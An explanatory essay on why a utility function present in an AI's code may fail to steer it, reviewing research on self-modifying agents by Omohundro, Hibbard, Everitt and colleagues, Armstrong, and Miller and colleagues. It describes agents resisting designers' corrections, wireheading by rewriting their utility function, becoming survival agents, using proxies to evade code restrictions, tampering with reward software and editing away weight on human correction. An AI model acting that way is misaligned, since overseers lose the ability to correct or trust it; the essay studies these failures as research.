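# Why a utility function can be present in an AI's code yet fail to steer its behaviour

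## What it means for a utility function to steer an agent

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Economists have long used utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty. Researchers who study advanced AI adopted them to study what a machine would do if it could rewrite its own program. They have often treated the function as the machine's goal, so that knowing the function means knowing what the machine is trying to achieve.

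A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but this alone doesn't make an agent act. Other parts of the program must read those numbers, combine them with estimates of what each action would cause, compare the results, and carry out the chosen action. Any of these parts can break or change while the utility function stays the same.

### The parts of an expected-utility agent

Suppose a robot has to carry a load across a river. It can take a fast route over an old bridge or a careful route along a longer road. Its utility function gives the fast route 10 if the bridge is sound and -90 if it is broken, and gives the careful route 4 either way. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to the subject, points out that doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves behaviour unchanged. Only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities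 matter. Compared with the careful route, the fast route gains the robot 6 if the bridge is sound and loses it 94 if the bridge is broken.

The belief function supplies the probabilities that the agent assigns to states of the world and to the results of its actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a function that takes all the agent's past actions and observations, plus a proposed next action, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the bridge being broken. The utilities are independent of this probability, so driving onto a broken bridge is worth -90 however likely the bridge is to be broken.

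Expected utility joins the two. For an action *a*, it is the sum of the utilities *U* of the possible outcomes *o*, each multiplied by its probability *P* given that action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The fast route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-90) = 0, and the careful route has an expected utility of 4. If *p* is the chance of a broken bridge, the fast route's expected utility is 10 - 100*p*, which exceeds 4 only when *p* is below 0.06. The formula above uses the probabilities unchanged, but some agents, including people, apply probability weighting, which transforms the probabilities before multiplying them by the utilities, for instance by inflating small ones.

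The robot still needs a decision rule to turn these two numbers into a choice. The standard rule picks the option with the highest expected utility, but a program could have the same utilities and beliefs and use a different rule. If the programmer had typed "min" instead of "max", the robot would compute the same 0 and 4, pick the option with the lower number, and drive over the bridge.

The rule can pick only from the options that the program lists. Suppose the route planner never produces the careful route, and the only alternative to driving fast is staying put, which is worth -5. Driving fast is worth 0, so the robot now drives fast, although its utilities, beliefs and decision rule have not changed. Every practical agent works from a shortened list like this because, as Arbital acknowledges, considering every possibility in a complicated problem takes too much computation. Everitt and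 colleagues describe a limit that more computing power cannot remove. In their model, an agent can choose its own next policy, which is a complete plan that gives an action for every history the agent might meet, but it has to choose the policy by name. Those histories themselves contain choices of policy, so if every policy could be chosen, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot select them however high their expected utility.

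The last step is execution, which turns the chosen option into movement. If a wiring fault sends the "careful" command to the motor routine for the fast route, the robot crosses the bridge even though its calculation was correct. If the robot knows about the fault, its belief function includes the probability of that error, and the robot can plan around it.

### Represented, consulted, steering

Saying that an AI "has" a utility function can mean any of three things. The function is represented if the system stores it in a form that an inspector could read, whether or not anything uses it. It is consulted if the procedure that produces the agent's actions calls it. It steers the agent if changing the function alone would change the agent's actions in the way one would predict from its content. Reading the code can show that a function is represented, and tracing the running program can show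 that it is consulted. Showing that it steers requires an experiment, or an argument about how one would turn out.

It is easy to build a robot that represents a utility function but isn't steered by it. Suppose the robot's memory holds the bridge utilities, but its actions come from a lookup table with the single entry "always fast", and the program never calls the function. If the utility of the careful route were raised from 4 to 400, the robot would still drive over the bridge. This is a disconnected function, meaning a represented utility function that would not change the agent's actions if it were altered. A function can be disconnected even if the program calls it. If the program computes the utilities 0 and 4, writes both to a log and then runs the line "go fast", someone watching the trace will see the function being evaluated, but it will have no influence on the route.

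A redirected utility function still affects actions, but through beliefs, inputs or rules that make the agent act against the ranking the function would give with accurate information. For example, the robot with the missing route is using its function, because it would stay put if the value of staying put were raised from -5 to 1. Yet it drives onto a bridge that the same function would rank below the road if given the full list of routes. An edit that lowered the robot's stored estimate of the chance of a broken bridge below 0.06 would have the same effect by changing its beliefs. Bad luck does not count as redirection. If the true chance of a broken bridge is 0.03, the fast route is worth 7, and a robot that takes it and falls into the river has still followed its utility function.

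The two failures need different repairs. Improving the utilities does not help a robot whose utility function is disconnected, because the values never reach the motors. If the function is redirected, improving the utilities may appear to work. For example, someone could keep the second robot off the bridge by raising the utility of staying put, but the robot would then never deliver anything.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a utility function is steering an agent. A robot with the table entry "always careful" acts just as the expected-utility robot does, as long as the chance of a broken bridge stays above 0.06. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose counting a system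 as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change which actions it chooses, and they give a procedure for finding such systems by intervention.

The paper's smallest example is a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change. If the mouse switches to the left, the experimenter can draw an arrow from the mechanism that fixes the payoff to the mechanism that fixes the choice. A further test separates what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. When its position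 no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued position only as a means to the cheese.

This is close to a test of steering, except that Kenton and colleagues change how the world produces the payoff, whereas a test of steering changes the stored function. Their proof that the procedure recovers the right picture assumes that every agent involved maximises expected utility under every intervention, and that the experimenter can set any mechanism at will. Few real systems are guaranteed to meet either assumption.

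The size of the edit matters too. Raising the value of a good fast crossing from 10 to 11 increases the expected utility of the fast route from 0 to 0.9, but the robot still takes the road. It switches only when the value passes about 14.4. Doubling all the utilities gives 0 for the fast route and 8 for the road, so the robot again chooses the road. An edit that doesn't change behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the utility function is disconnected from behaviour, unless the edit was large enough to reverse the ranking of the options.

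Whether a utility function steers a system also depends on what we count as part of the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known of the change. The table "always careful" may have a similar history. An engineer may have worked out the 0 and the 4 on paper and then hard-coded the answer. In that case the utility function steered the engineer, and it steers the robot only as long as somebody keeps revising the table.

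### Utility and reward

Utility is a number the agent assigns to an outcome, whereas reward is a number it receives as a signal. The robot assigns a utility of -90 to driving onto a broken bridge, whether or not it ever receives a signal that this has happened. A reward of -90 would arrive only after the fall, and a robot with a receiver that didn't work would never get it.

Reinforcement learning builds agents around reward signals. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own model, where each percept contains an observation and a reward, and the utility function returns the latest reward. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward, so reward takes the place of *U* in the formula. *Learning What to Value* (2011) likewise describes reinforcement learning as able to define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards. For the same reason,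 *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets such agents aside and discusses only machines whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs.

That description does not automatically fit a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network between actions, but the reward is not an input to the network's decisions. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* illustrates this with a thought experiment. A designer trains an agent on mazes whose exit doors are always red, freezes its policy, and moves it to mazes with blue exits and red objects. The agent might find the blue doors, blunder into walls, or make its way competently to the red objects. In the last case, it would be odd to call reaching the exit its goal, even though reaching the exit is what earned the reward. *Two notions of a goal* uses "target states" for what a learned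 policy pursues and "success metric" for what the reward function outputs.

Once a network has finished training, its reward function is disconnected from its actions. The function may sit in the same code repository as the network, but anyone can edit it without changing what the network does. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the training process counts as an agent because it adapts, while the frozen policy generally does not. The reward function does not determine what the trained policy pursues. *Utility ≠ Reward* makes the stronger claim that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That argument seems too quick, since people pursue many things they know only through a mental model, and a trained network might have a model of its reward.

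*Utility versus Reward function* proves an equivalence between utility functions and reward functions, but only for logically omniscient agents, which already know every logical consequence of what they know. For other agents, the choice between the two is practical. A utility function suits a designer who knows which outcomes are ideal, while a reward function suits one who knows the best local moves but may not know where they should lead.

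### Why self-modification raises the question

Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own code, beliefs, utility function or future policy. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems" from corruption. Protecting the function appeals to engineers because they can compare the stored function with a saved copy. But that comparison checks only one part of the agent, so the robot with the lookup table, the robot with "min" for "max" and the robot whose planner omits the road all pass it.

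Everitt and colleagues make this separation explicit in a model of policy modification, where each action both does something in the world and names the policy that will choose the next action. The utility function and the beliefs never change. They call an agent ignorant if it forecasts its future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions, and they prove that such an agent assigns the same value to an action whatever new policy is attached to it. Suppose the bridge robot is ignorant in this sense and has ten deliveries ahead, each past a different bridge of the same kind. On the first delivery it takes the road, and it may at the same moment install "always fast" for the rest. It forecasts 40 in either case, but if it installs the new policy, the true expectation is 4 for the first delivery and 0 for the other nine. The robot has no motive to make or avoid this edit, and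 checking the utility function afterwards would reveal nothing wrong.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide the modifiable machinery more finely, into five parts: the learner's update rules, the range of hypotheses it can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate underneath, and the filter that decides which edits to accept. Utility is separate from these, and the agent uses it to judge each edit. They prove that if the family of models the agent can reach grows richer without limit, edits that each raise utility on the evidence at hand can together make a learnable task unlearnable. Their simplest case is a learner that keeps adding higher powers to a polynomial because every addition looks like an improvement. The proof assumes independent data from a fixed source and, mostly, edits of one kind at a time. Under these assumptions,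 an agent can follow its utility function at every step and still lose the guarantee that its beliefs will track the world.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) treat the reward or utility interface as one of five components. They argue that safety work focused on this component is incomplete if the agent can still edit what it can represent, how it learns and which edits it accepts. They describe a learner with one channel for task reward and another for human correction. The learner edits its update rule until the weight on correction is close to zero, yet still performs well at its task. Their taxonomy is grounded in theory, and they do not claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

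*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that modify themselves, including their prompts, as existing systems such as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine already do. It keeps the reward function fixed, while each update changes the agent that will write the next modification. Its guarantees apply to that fixed reward and extend to what the paper calls ideal utility only under an additional condition.

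## The case that a rational agent keeps its utility function in force

An agent that can rewrite its own program can judge possible rewrites only by the goals it has now. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) built the best-known argument that an advanced AI would keep its utility function in force from this premise. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that an AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

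### Judging a change by present goals

The argument needs only a minimal definition of intelligence. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, defines a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal can be anything, and the system can be a neural network, a theorem prover or any other design. A powerful system can take actions that change its own software or hardware, and these have unusually lasting effects. A more efficient algorithm improves performance for the rest of the system's existence, and a mistaken edit to the goals does harm for just as long. The original paper, which Omohundro (2024) reprints in Polish, describes two ways an edit can go wrong. The system may stop working and be unable to promote its goals at all, or it may alter its internal description of the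 goals and then act in ways that fail to achieve its present ones. Either would be a disaster by the system's present standards, so it has reason to study a modification closely before making it.

Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. A random mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them. When the agent compares a future in which it loves books with one in which it burns them, it uses its current goal, by which the burning is a loss. Its later self might be delighted with the fires, but that delight has no value under its current goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to a much milder change. A chess robot would resist an attempt to add checkers to its utility function, because it would then play less chess.

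Designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro expects the system to make them explicit in a utility function, because its later versions will also modify themselves, and those modifications can serve the present goals only if the goals are clear. He concludes that the system should also guard this function, since any change to it would completely change the system's future behaviour. This is too strong, because doubling every utility would change nothing. But the system has the same reasons to guard its decision rule, its beliefs and everything else that connects the function to action. The book-lover wants a future in which books survive, and a later self that kept the right utilities but chose the action with the lowest expected utility would burn them.

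Omohundro thinks forbidding a powerful AI to modify itself is hopeless. If an operating system blocks the AI's access to its own code, and changing that code would serve the AI's goals, the AI will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If the designers instead make it averse to editing its source code, it could build a proxy agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer on top of its program and edit that layer. The source code, including the utility function, would still match the saved copy, but the proxy or the added layer would make the decisions.

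Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has a physical form. An agent's function might refer to itself, for example by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero, and the agent would then do best by overwriting it. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a term that values revenge, whatever the harm to itself, and show it to an opponent as a deterrent. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds cases of duress. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would accept new goals that keep some of its old ones rather than be destroyed.

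### A first proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, put a version of the argument into mathematics. At each step his agent chooses an action and also the policy that will make the next choice. If a policy *π* responds to the history *h* by taking the action *a′* and handing over to the policy *π′*, its value is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

Here *u* is the utility function and *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The last term averages over the observations that might follow the action. The same *u* scores every step, whichever policy the agent is following by then. Hibbard's agent, *π\**, always picks the combination of action and next policy with the highest value.

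His Proposition 4 is that this agent never replaces itself. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy would be strictly better than keeping *π\**. Each policy's value is an average over the possible next observations, so the other policy must do better after at least one of them. The utility already collected is the same for both, so the other policy must then choose a better combination of action and next policy than *π\** would. But *π\** by definition makes the best available choice after every history, so no such policy exists.

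Hibbard assumes that the discount stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, follows the same rule. Without this rule, Hibbard's proof shows only that staying unmodified is among the best options, and an agent that broke ties by coin toss could still change.

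The proposition also seems to imply that an agent would never improve its own predictions. Hibbard replies that an agent looking ahead has to use its current prediction model, and it cannot use that model to show that another would be more accurate. The agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history. His framework includes this process but doesn't count it as self-modification.

### Changing the policy and changing the utility function

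Everitt and colleagues aim to formalise the same argument and find where it fails. They study two kinds of self-modification. The first is policy modification, the kind open to the bridge robot, which by definition leaves the utility function unchanged. In the second, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. Both kinds can lead to the same behaviour, because every policy is optimal for some utility function.

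Both models deliberately let the agent make practically any modification to itself at any moment, without penalty. The definition of self-modification covers both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. Ordinary learning does not count. A program that uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, changes which action it takes in which state, but a single fixed rule still determines its next action from its whole history.

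The outcome depends on how the agent values its future. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the agent's next action, and *h′* the history once the agent has received the next percept. At time *t* the agent has the utility function *u*<sub>t</sub> and the policy *π*, and its action may install a new function *u*<sub>t+1</sub> or a new policy *π*<sub>t+1</sub>. *Q* is the value of an action, and *V* is the value of carrying on from a history under the policy in its superscript. Everitt and colleagues define a hedonistic, an ignorant and a realistic value function, in that order:

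$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h')\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}_t(h')\,\right]$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts that future as if it will keep its present policy. A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts what any new policy it installs would do.

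The paper's example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's utility function returns the latest reward. The designer hopes the program will look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

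To see how the three valuations differ, suppose the program averages a reward of 0.6 per move, it would average 0.2 if it stopped trying to do well in the game, and *γ* is 0.9. A steady reward of *x* per move is then worth 10*x* in total. The program can send the command in the same step as an ordinary move.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act later | Value of never using the command | Value of using it |
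|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | The present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The newly installed one | 6 | 2.4 |

The realistic figure is 0.6 for the current move plus 0.9 × 2 for the careless play that follows.

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic row. Utility at any step is at most 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *γ*). A hedonistic agent that installs the constant function and keeps it installed reaches this maximum whatever it does in the world, so the rewrite is optimal after any history. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds if the agent correctly forecasts its later policy. Better foresight therefore does not fix the problem, because the agent still scores the future with the wrong function.

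After the rewrite, the constant function gives the chess program no reason to prefer one move to another. The program still has a reason to stop people from restoring the old function, because a hedonistic agent cares what its function will be later. In the worst case, it becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which cares only about staying in existence to enjoy its deluded rewards. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which result. An inspector could at least detect this failure, because the stored function would no longer match the original.

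### Bad behaviour with an intact utility function

The ignorant agent can fail without leaving that trace. To prove Theorem 15, Everitt and colleagues compare two plans that take the same action in the world and differ only in one self-modification. The agent ignores modifications when it predicts percepts, so it expects the same percepts from both plans. It predicts its later actions from its current policy, which doesn't depend on past modifications either, and it scores the resulting histories with the same utility function. The sums that give the two plans' values are therefore equal term by term, so the plans have the same value.

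The bridge robot that could install "always fast" with no apparent loss was an agent of this kind. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an ignorant agent can choose optimally by its own value function and still perform arbitrarily badly, as measured by the original utility function. In the policy model, this happens without any change to the utility function the designers wrote. If the chess program's new policy is a fixed list of moves, the function is disconnected, and editing it to reward losing would not change any of the moves. If the new policy consults the function and picks the lowest-rated move, the function is redirected, so it still affects play but now steers the program towards losing.

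Theorem 15 shows only that nothing in the agent's calculation prevents such a change, not that the agent will make it. Hibbard's rule of changing only for a strict improvement would stop an ignorant agent from making idle changes, and Everitt and colleagues point out that his proposition holds for ignorant agents as well. But the rule offers little protection outside the model, because there the agent cannot freely combine any action with any modification. Suppose the Mars rover could save an hour by taking a route so rough that it would damage the computer. An ignorant rover counts the hour saved but not the damage, so it rates the rough route as strictly better.

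Giving the agent more knowledge may not help. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have a model of the world that includes self-modification and still optimise the ignorant value function. Its memory would contain the correct prediction that the edit will ruin its chess, but the calculation that selects its actions would not use that prediction.

### Why a realistic agent makes only harmless changes

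Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function measures expected utility by the original function under the policies that will really be in charge. The part that needs proof is that the agent's later policies will go on acting well, even though each one comes from a choice made by the one before. Theorem 16 establishes this for an agent whose first policy, *π*<sub>1</sub>, is optimal. If *π*<sub>t</sub> is the policy in charge at time *t*, then

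$$Q^{\text{re}}_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q^{\text{re}}_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

for every history *h* that the agent actually reaches. By the original utility function, the action that the current policy chooses is worth exactly as much as the action that the original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction on time steps. There is always an optimal policy that never modifies itself and ignores past modifications, so earlier modifications cannot change the best value still available. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that the policy at some later step chooses optimally, and that one available successor would act badly after just one of the possible next percepts. The belief function gives every percept a probability above zero, so this flaw makes the successor's expected value lower than that of the original policy, and an optimal policy will not choose it. The next policy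 must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the step after that.

In the chess example, suppose a candidate policy would blunder only after one rare reply, which has a probability of 0.001, and that the blunder would reduce later value by 0.5. Installing the candidate then loses 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00045. A realistic program would reject the candidate over a loss this small, and a program that sensitive would easily reject the command that sets its utility to 1.

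This result is stronger than Proposition 4. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. Harmless modifications can be useful, for instance when they speed up a computation without changing its results. A penalty that exempted exactly the useful changes would be hard to write, so the utility functions in the model do not penalize self-modification.

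The theorem therefore constrains what the agent does, but not how it chooses its actions. A realistic chess program could replace its calculation with an enormous table of the best moves, which would disconnect its utility function and leave its play just as good. But such a table would have to cover every possible observation. The bridge robot could install "always careful" without losing expected utility only if no possible observation would bring its estimate of the chance of a broken bridge below 0.06. If such an observation is possible, the table must contain the fast route for that case.

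### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 16 requires the first policy to optimise perfectly, choosing the best action after every history. No real agent meets this standard, and a program whose estimates were off by 0.001 could easily install the candidate that is worse by 0.00045. Hibbard notes that even AIXI, the theoretical agent on which much of this work builds, cannot be computed with finite resources. Whether the result also holds for agents that reason imperfectly is a separate question.

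In the model, the agent also has to understand fully what each modification will do. A real agent might install a patch and misjudge its effects. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn what modifications do.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that self-modification neither changes the agent's beliefs nor affects what they predict. They call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it excludes environments that respond to the agent's code, as well as one of the simplest ways to redirect a utility function, an edit like the one that made the bridge robot underestimate the danger.

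Finally, the guarantee holds for any sequence of percepts, but only for histories that the agent reaches through its own choices. A later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that would arise only if the agent had acted differently. These instructions should never matter, because the agent never expects to use them. But if a hardware fault made the chess program submit a move it had not chosen, the program could land in one of those situations, and Theorem 16 would not cover its next move.

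Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the agent's changes to itself. A realistic chess program won't rewrite its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess software to get high rewards without winning.

### The price of keeping the function

A utility function that stays in force is useful only if it was a good one to begin with. Everitt and colleagues list three drawbacks of keeping it in force, the most direct being that the agent resists correction. If the designers later try to fix a mistake in the original function, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason that the book-lover resists the arsonist. It judges the correction by the mistaken function and so sees it as a loss.

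Agents meant to learn their values have a related problem. If learning works by changing the utility function as evidence comes in, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because its present function gives a low score to a future under different values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a subtler version. An agent that can learn its values by asking a question may avoid asking it, or may word it to get the answer it prefers. He adds that a designer cannot solve this by starting the agent without any values, since it would then have no motivation to do anything, including learning. A designer may be able to avoid the problem by keeping a single function fixed and having the agent learn what that function favours. Everitt and colleagues' objection applies to designs in which the initial function changes.

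The remaining drawback is that a realistic agent may stop exploring. Designers often make an agent act at random on a small share of its steps, so that it discovers things its current beliefs would lead it to overlook. Suppose the bridge robot chooses at random between its two routes on one delivery in ten. It then takes the fast route on one delivery in twenty, and its expected utility per delivery falls from 4 to 3.8. If it is certain that a tenth of the bridges are broken, it expects to learn nothing from the random choices, so a realistic robot would remove them. If the true share is 3 per cent, the robot will never discover that the fast route is worth 7.

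### When other agents can read the function

The proofs also assume that nobody else reacts to the agent's code. Hibbard assumes that the environment has no access to the program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts are independent of modifications. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) drop this assumption in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an AI that lives among other powerful agents will often gain by changing its utility function if it cares how the others treat it and they can at least partly observe the function.

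Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can sometimes do better by its present utility function if it changes that function. It can't always take the better course of action and keep the function, because sometimes that course includes the change itself. In their extreme case, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner threatens to kill you and destroy everything you value unless you change what you want. Pretending will not work, because the scanner would reveal it.

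Promises are a less violent example. Alice can be nice or mean to the AI, which promises her a reward for being nice. Suppose that her niceness adds 10 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does best by keeping the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 0. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise subtracts 5, giving the reward becomes its best move. Alice can now trust it, and the AI ends up with 7 by its old function. Concern for its reputation might also lead the AI to keep its promises, without any change to its utility function. But Miller and colleagues doubt that reputation is always enough, partly because an AI that can edit itself could break a promise in public and then win back trust with another edit.

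Similar reasoning applies to threats, bargaining and blackmail. An AI that would hate to accept less than $80 of a shared $100 will probably get its $80, unless it meets another AI with the same preference, in which case both get nothing. Miller and colleagues also open their paper with a story about an AI that changes the algorithm behind its utility function. Its programmers worry that it is only pretending to care about people, so it rewrites the code that determines its utilities to make that code easier for humans to understand, without changing how the function would be described in plain language.

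Defenders of goal preservation can reply that none of this contradicts the original argument. The AI changes its utility function because the change scores better under its present function, and Omohundro had already listed the credible threat as an exception in 2008. Miller and colleagues accept the same criterion. In their view, a rational AI should change its function if and only if it expects to be better off as measured by its current one. An AI that makes paperclips would normally reject a switch to thumbtacks because it would judge the switch by counting paperclips. The disagreement is therefore about how common the exceptions are, which depends on how powerful the AI is relative to others and how fiercely they compete. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no need to reassure anyone. An AI with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes, and under fierce enough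 competition it might give up nearly all of its original goals to survive. The argument for this relies on game theory and invented scenarios, without data on real systems.

The reply supports the rule by which an agent judges changes, but not the conclusion that the utility function stays in force. When it is time to pay Alice, keeping the reward scores higher under the old function, but the AI pays anyway. Alice trusts the AI only because the old function no longer controls that decision.

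A series of changes can also leave an agent with a utility function that is unacceptable by its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each adopts a function that weights both equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their mixed function, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI now works to rid the universe of paperclips, although it approved each change by the function it had at the time. It could have protected itself by adding a rule, at the first change, against any later change that would be a loss by its original function. But its allies also need to know that the values they bargained for will last, and they will trust it less if its earlier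 selves have made those values easy to remove.

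## The case that utilities and probabilities steer only together

Someone who cannot edit an agent's utilities can still change its choices by changing the probabilities that multiply them. Suppose someone lowers the bridge robot's estimate of the chance of a broken bridge from 0.1 to 0.02. The fast route, previously worth 0, is now worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (-90) = 8. This is more than the careful route's 4, so the robot drives onto the bridge even though its utility function is unchanged.

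### Exchanging odds for utilities

Armstrong (2015) proved in *Utility vs Probability* that an edit like this has the same effect on choices as a particular edit to the utilities. He considers an event *X* that the agent cannot affect, and an agent that is choosing between two actions. Let *g*<sub>X</sub> be the utility that the agent gains by taking one action instead of the other if *X* happens, and *g*<sub>¬X</sub> the gain if it does not. The expected gain is

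$$G = P(X)\,g_X + P(\neg X)\,g_{\neg X}$$

Now double the odds of *X*, meaning the ratio of *P*(*X*) to *P*(¬*X*). The new probabilities are 2*P*(*X*)/Ω and *P*(¬*X*)/Ω, where Ω = 2*P*(*X*) + *P*(¬*X*) makes them add up to 1. The expected gain becomes

$$G' = \frac{2P(X)\,g_X + P(\neg X)\,g_{\neg X}}{\Omega}$$

The alternative edit leaves the probabilities alone and doubles every utility in the worlds where *X* happens. This doubles *g*<sub>X</sub>, so the expected gain is 2*P*(*X*)*g*<sub>X</sub> + *P*(¬*X*)*g*<sub>¬X</sub>. The two results differ only by the division by Ω, which is positive and the same for every pair of actions. The same action is therefore best under both edits, however many actions there are.

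Compared with taking the road, driving fast gains the robot 6 if the bridge is sound and loses it 94 if the bridge is broken. The odds of a sound bridge are 9 to 1, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 6 - 0.1 × 94 = -4, and the robot takes the road. Doubling the odds to 18 to 1 raises the expected gain to 1.4/1.9, or about 0.74. Doubling the utilities in the sound state instead raises it to 1.4. Both gains are positive, so the robot drives fast in either case.

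Any other positive factor works the same way. Lowering the probability of a broken bridge from 0.1 to 0.02 changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:49, which multiplies them by 9/49. An engineer can produce the same preference by leaving the probability at 0.1 and multiplying both broken-bridge utilities by 9/49.

| Robot | Chance of a broken bridge | Fast, if broken | Careful, if broken | Expected utility of fast | Expected utility of careful |
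|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | -90 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Edited belief | 0.02 | -90 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Edited utilities | 0.1 | -16.5 | 0.73 | 7.35 | 3.67 |

For both edited robots, the fast route is worth twice as much as the road. Rewriting an agent's beliefs can therefore change its behaviour in the same way as rewriting its utilities, even if its utilities are frozen. The proof that realistic agents make only harmless changes does not cover edits to beliefs. A robot that understood the edit in advance would refuse it because, given its current beliefs, the fast route is worth less than the road. But the edit could come from a bug, an outsider, or an agent that corrupts its own beliefs to obtain a high score.

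### Where the exchange breaks down

Changing the odds of a state can only multiply the utilities in that state by a positive number, so it cannot reverse a preference that holds in every state. Staying put is worth -5 and the careful route is worth 4 whether or not the bridge is sound, so no belief about the bridge will make the robot stay put, although a false belief about where the road leads could. A reader asked under Armstrong's post whether any agent could be redescribed as pursuing the "correct" goal with false beliefs. The answer was that this would not be easy, because turning a maximiser of a complex function into a minimiser would mean "redefining the entire universe". Swapping "sound" and "broken" in the robot's beliefs would partly reverse its behaviour, since a robot told that the bridge is broken would then drive onto it. But a full reversal would need a suitable false belief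 about everything the utility function depends on.

The proof also requires that the agent cannot affect *X*, because otherwise the effect of the edit can depend on the zero point of the utility function. Suppose the robot can send a repair crew ahead, which makes the bridge sound for certain but takes so long that the trip is worth only 3. If the engineer doubles the utilities in the sound state, the fast route is worth 9, the road 7.6 and the repair 6, so the robot takes the fast route. Now suppose the designers had originally added 100 to every utility, which makes no difference to the unedited robot. After the same doubling, the fast route is worth 199, the road 197.6 and the repair 206, so the robot sends the crew. The gap between the fast route and the road is 1.4 in both cases, because neither affects the bridge. But doubling larger utilities adds more to the value of a sound bridge,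 so the robot now gives up time to make the bridge sound.

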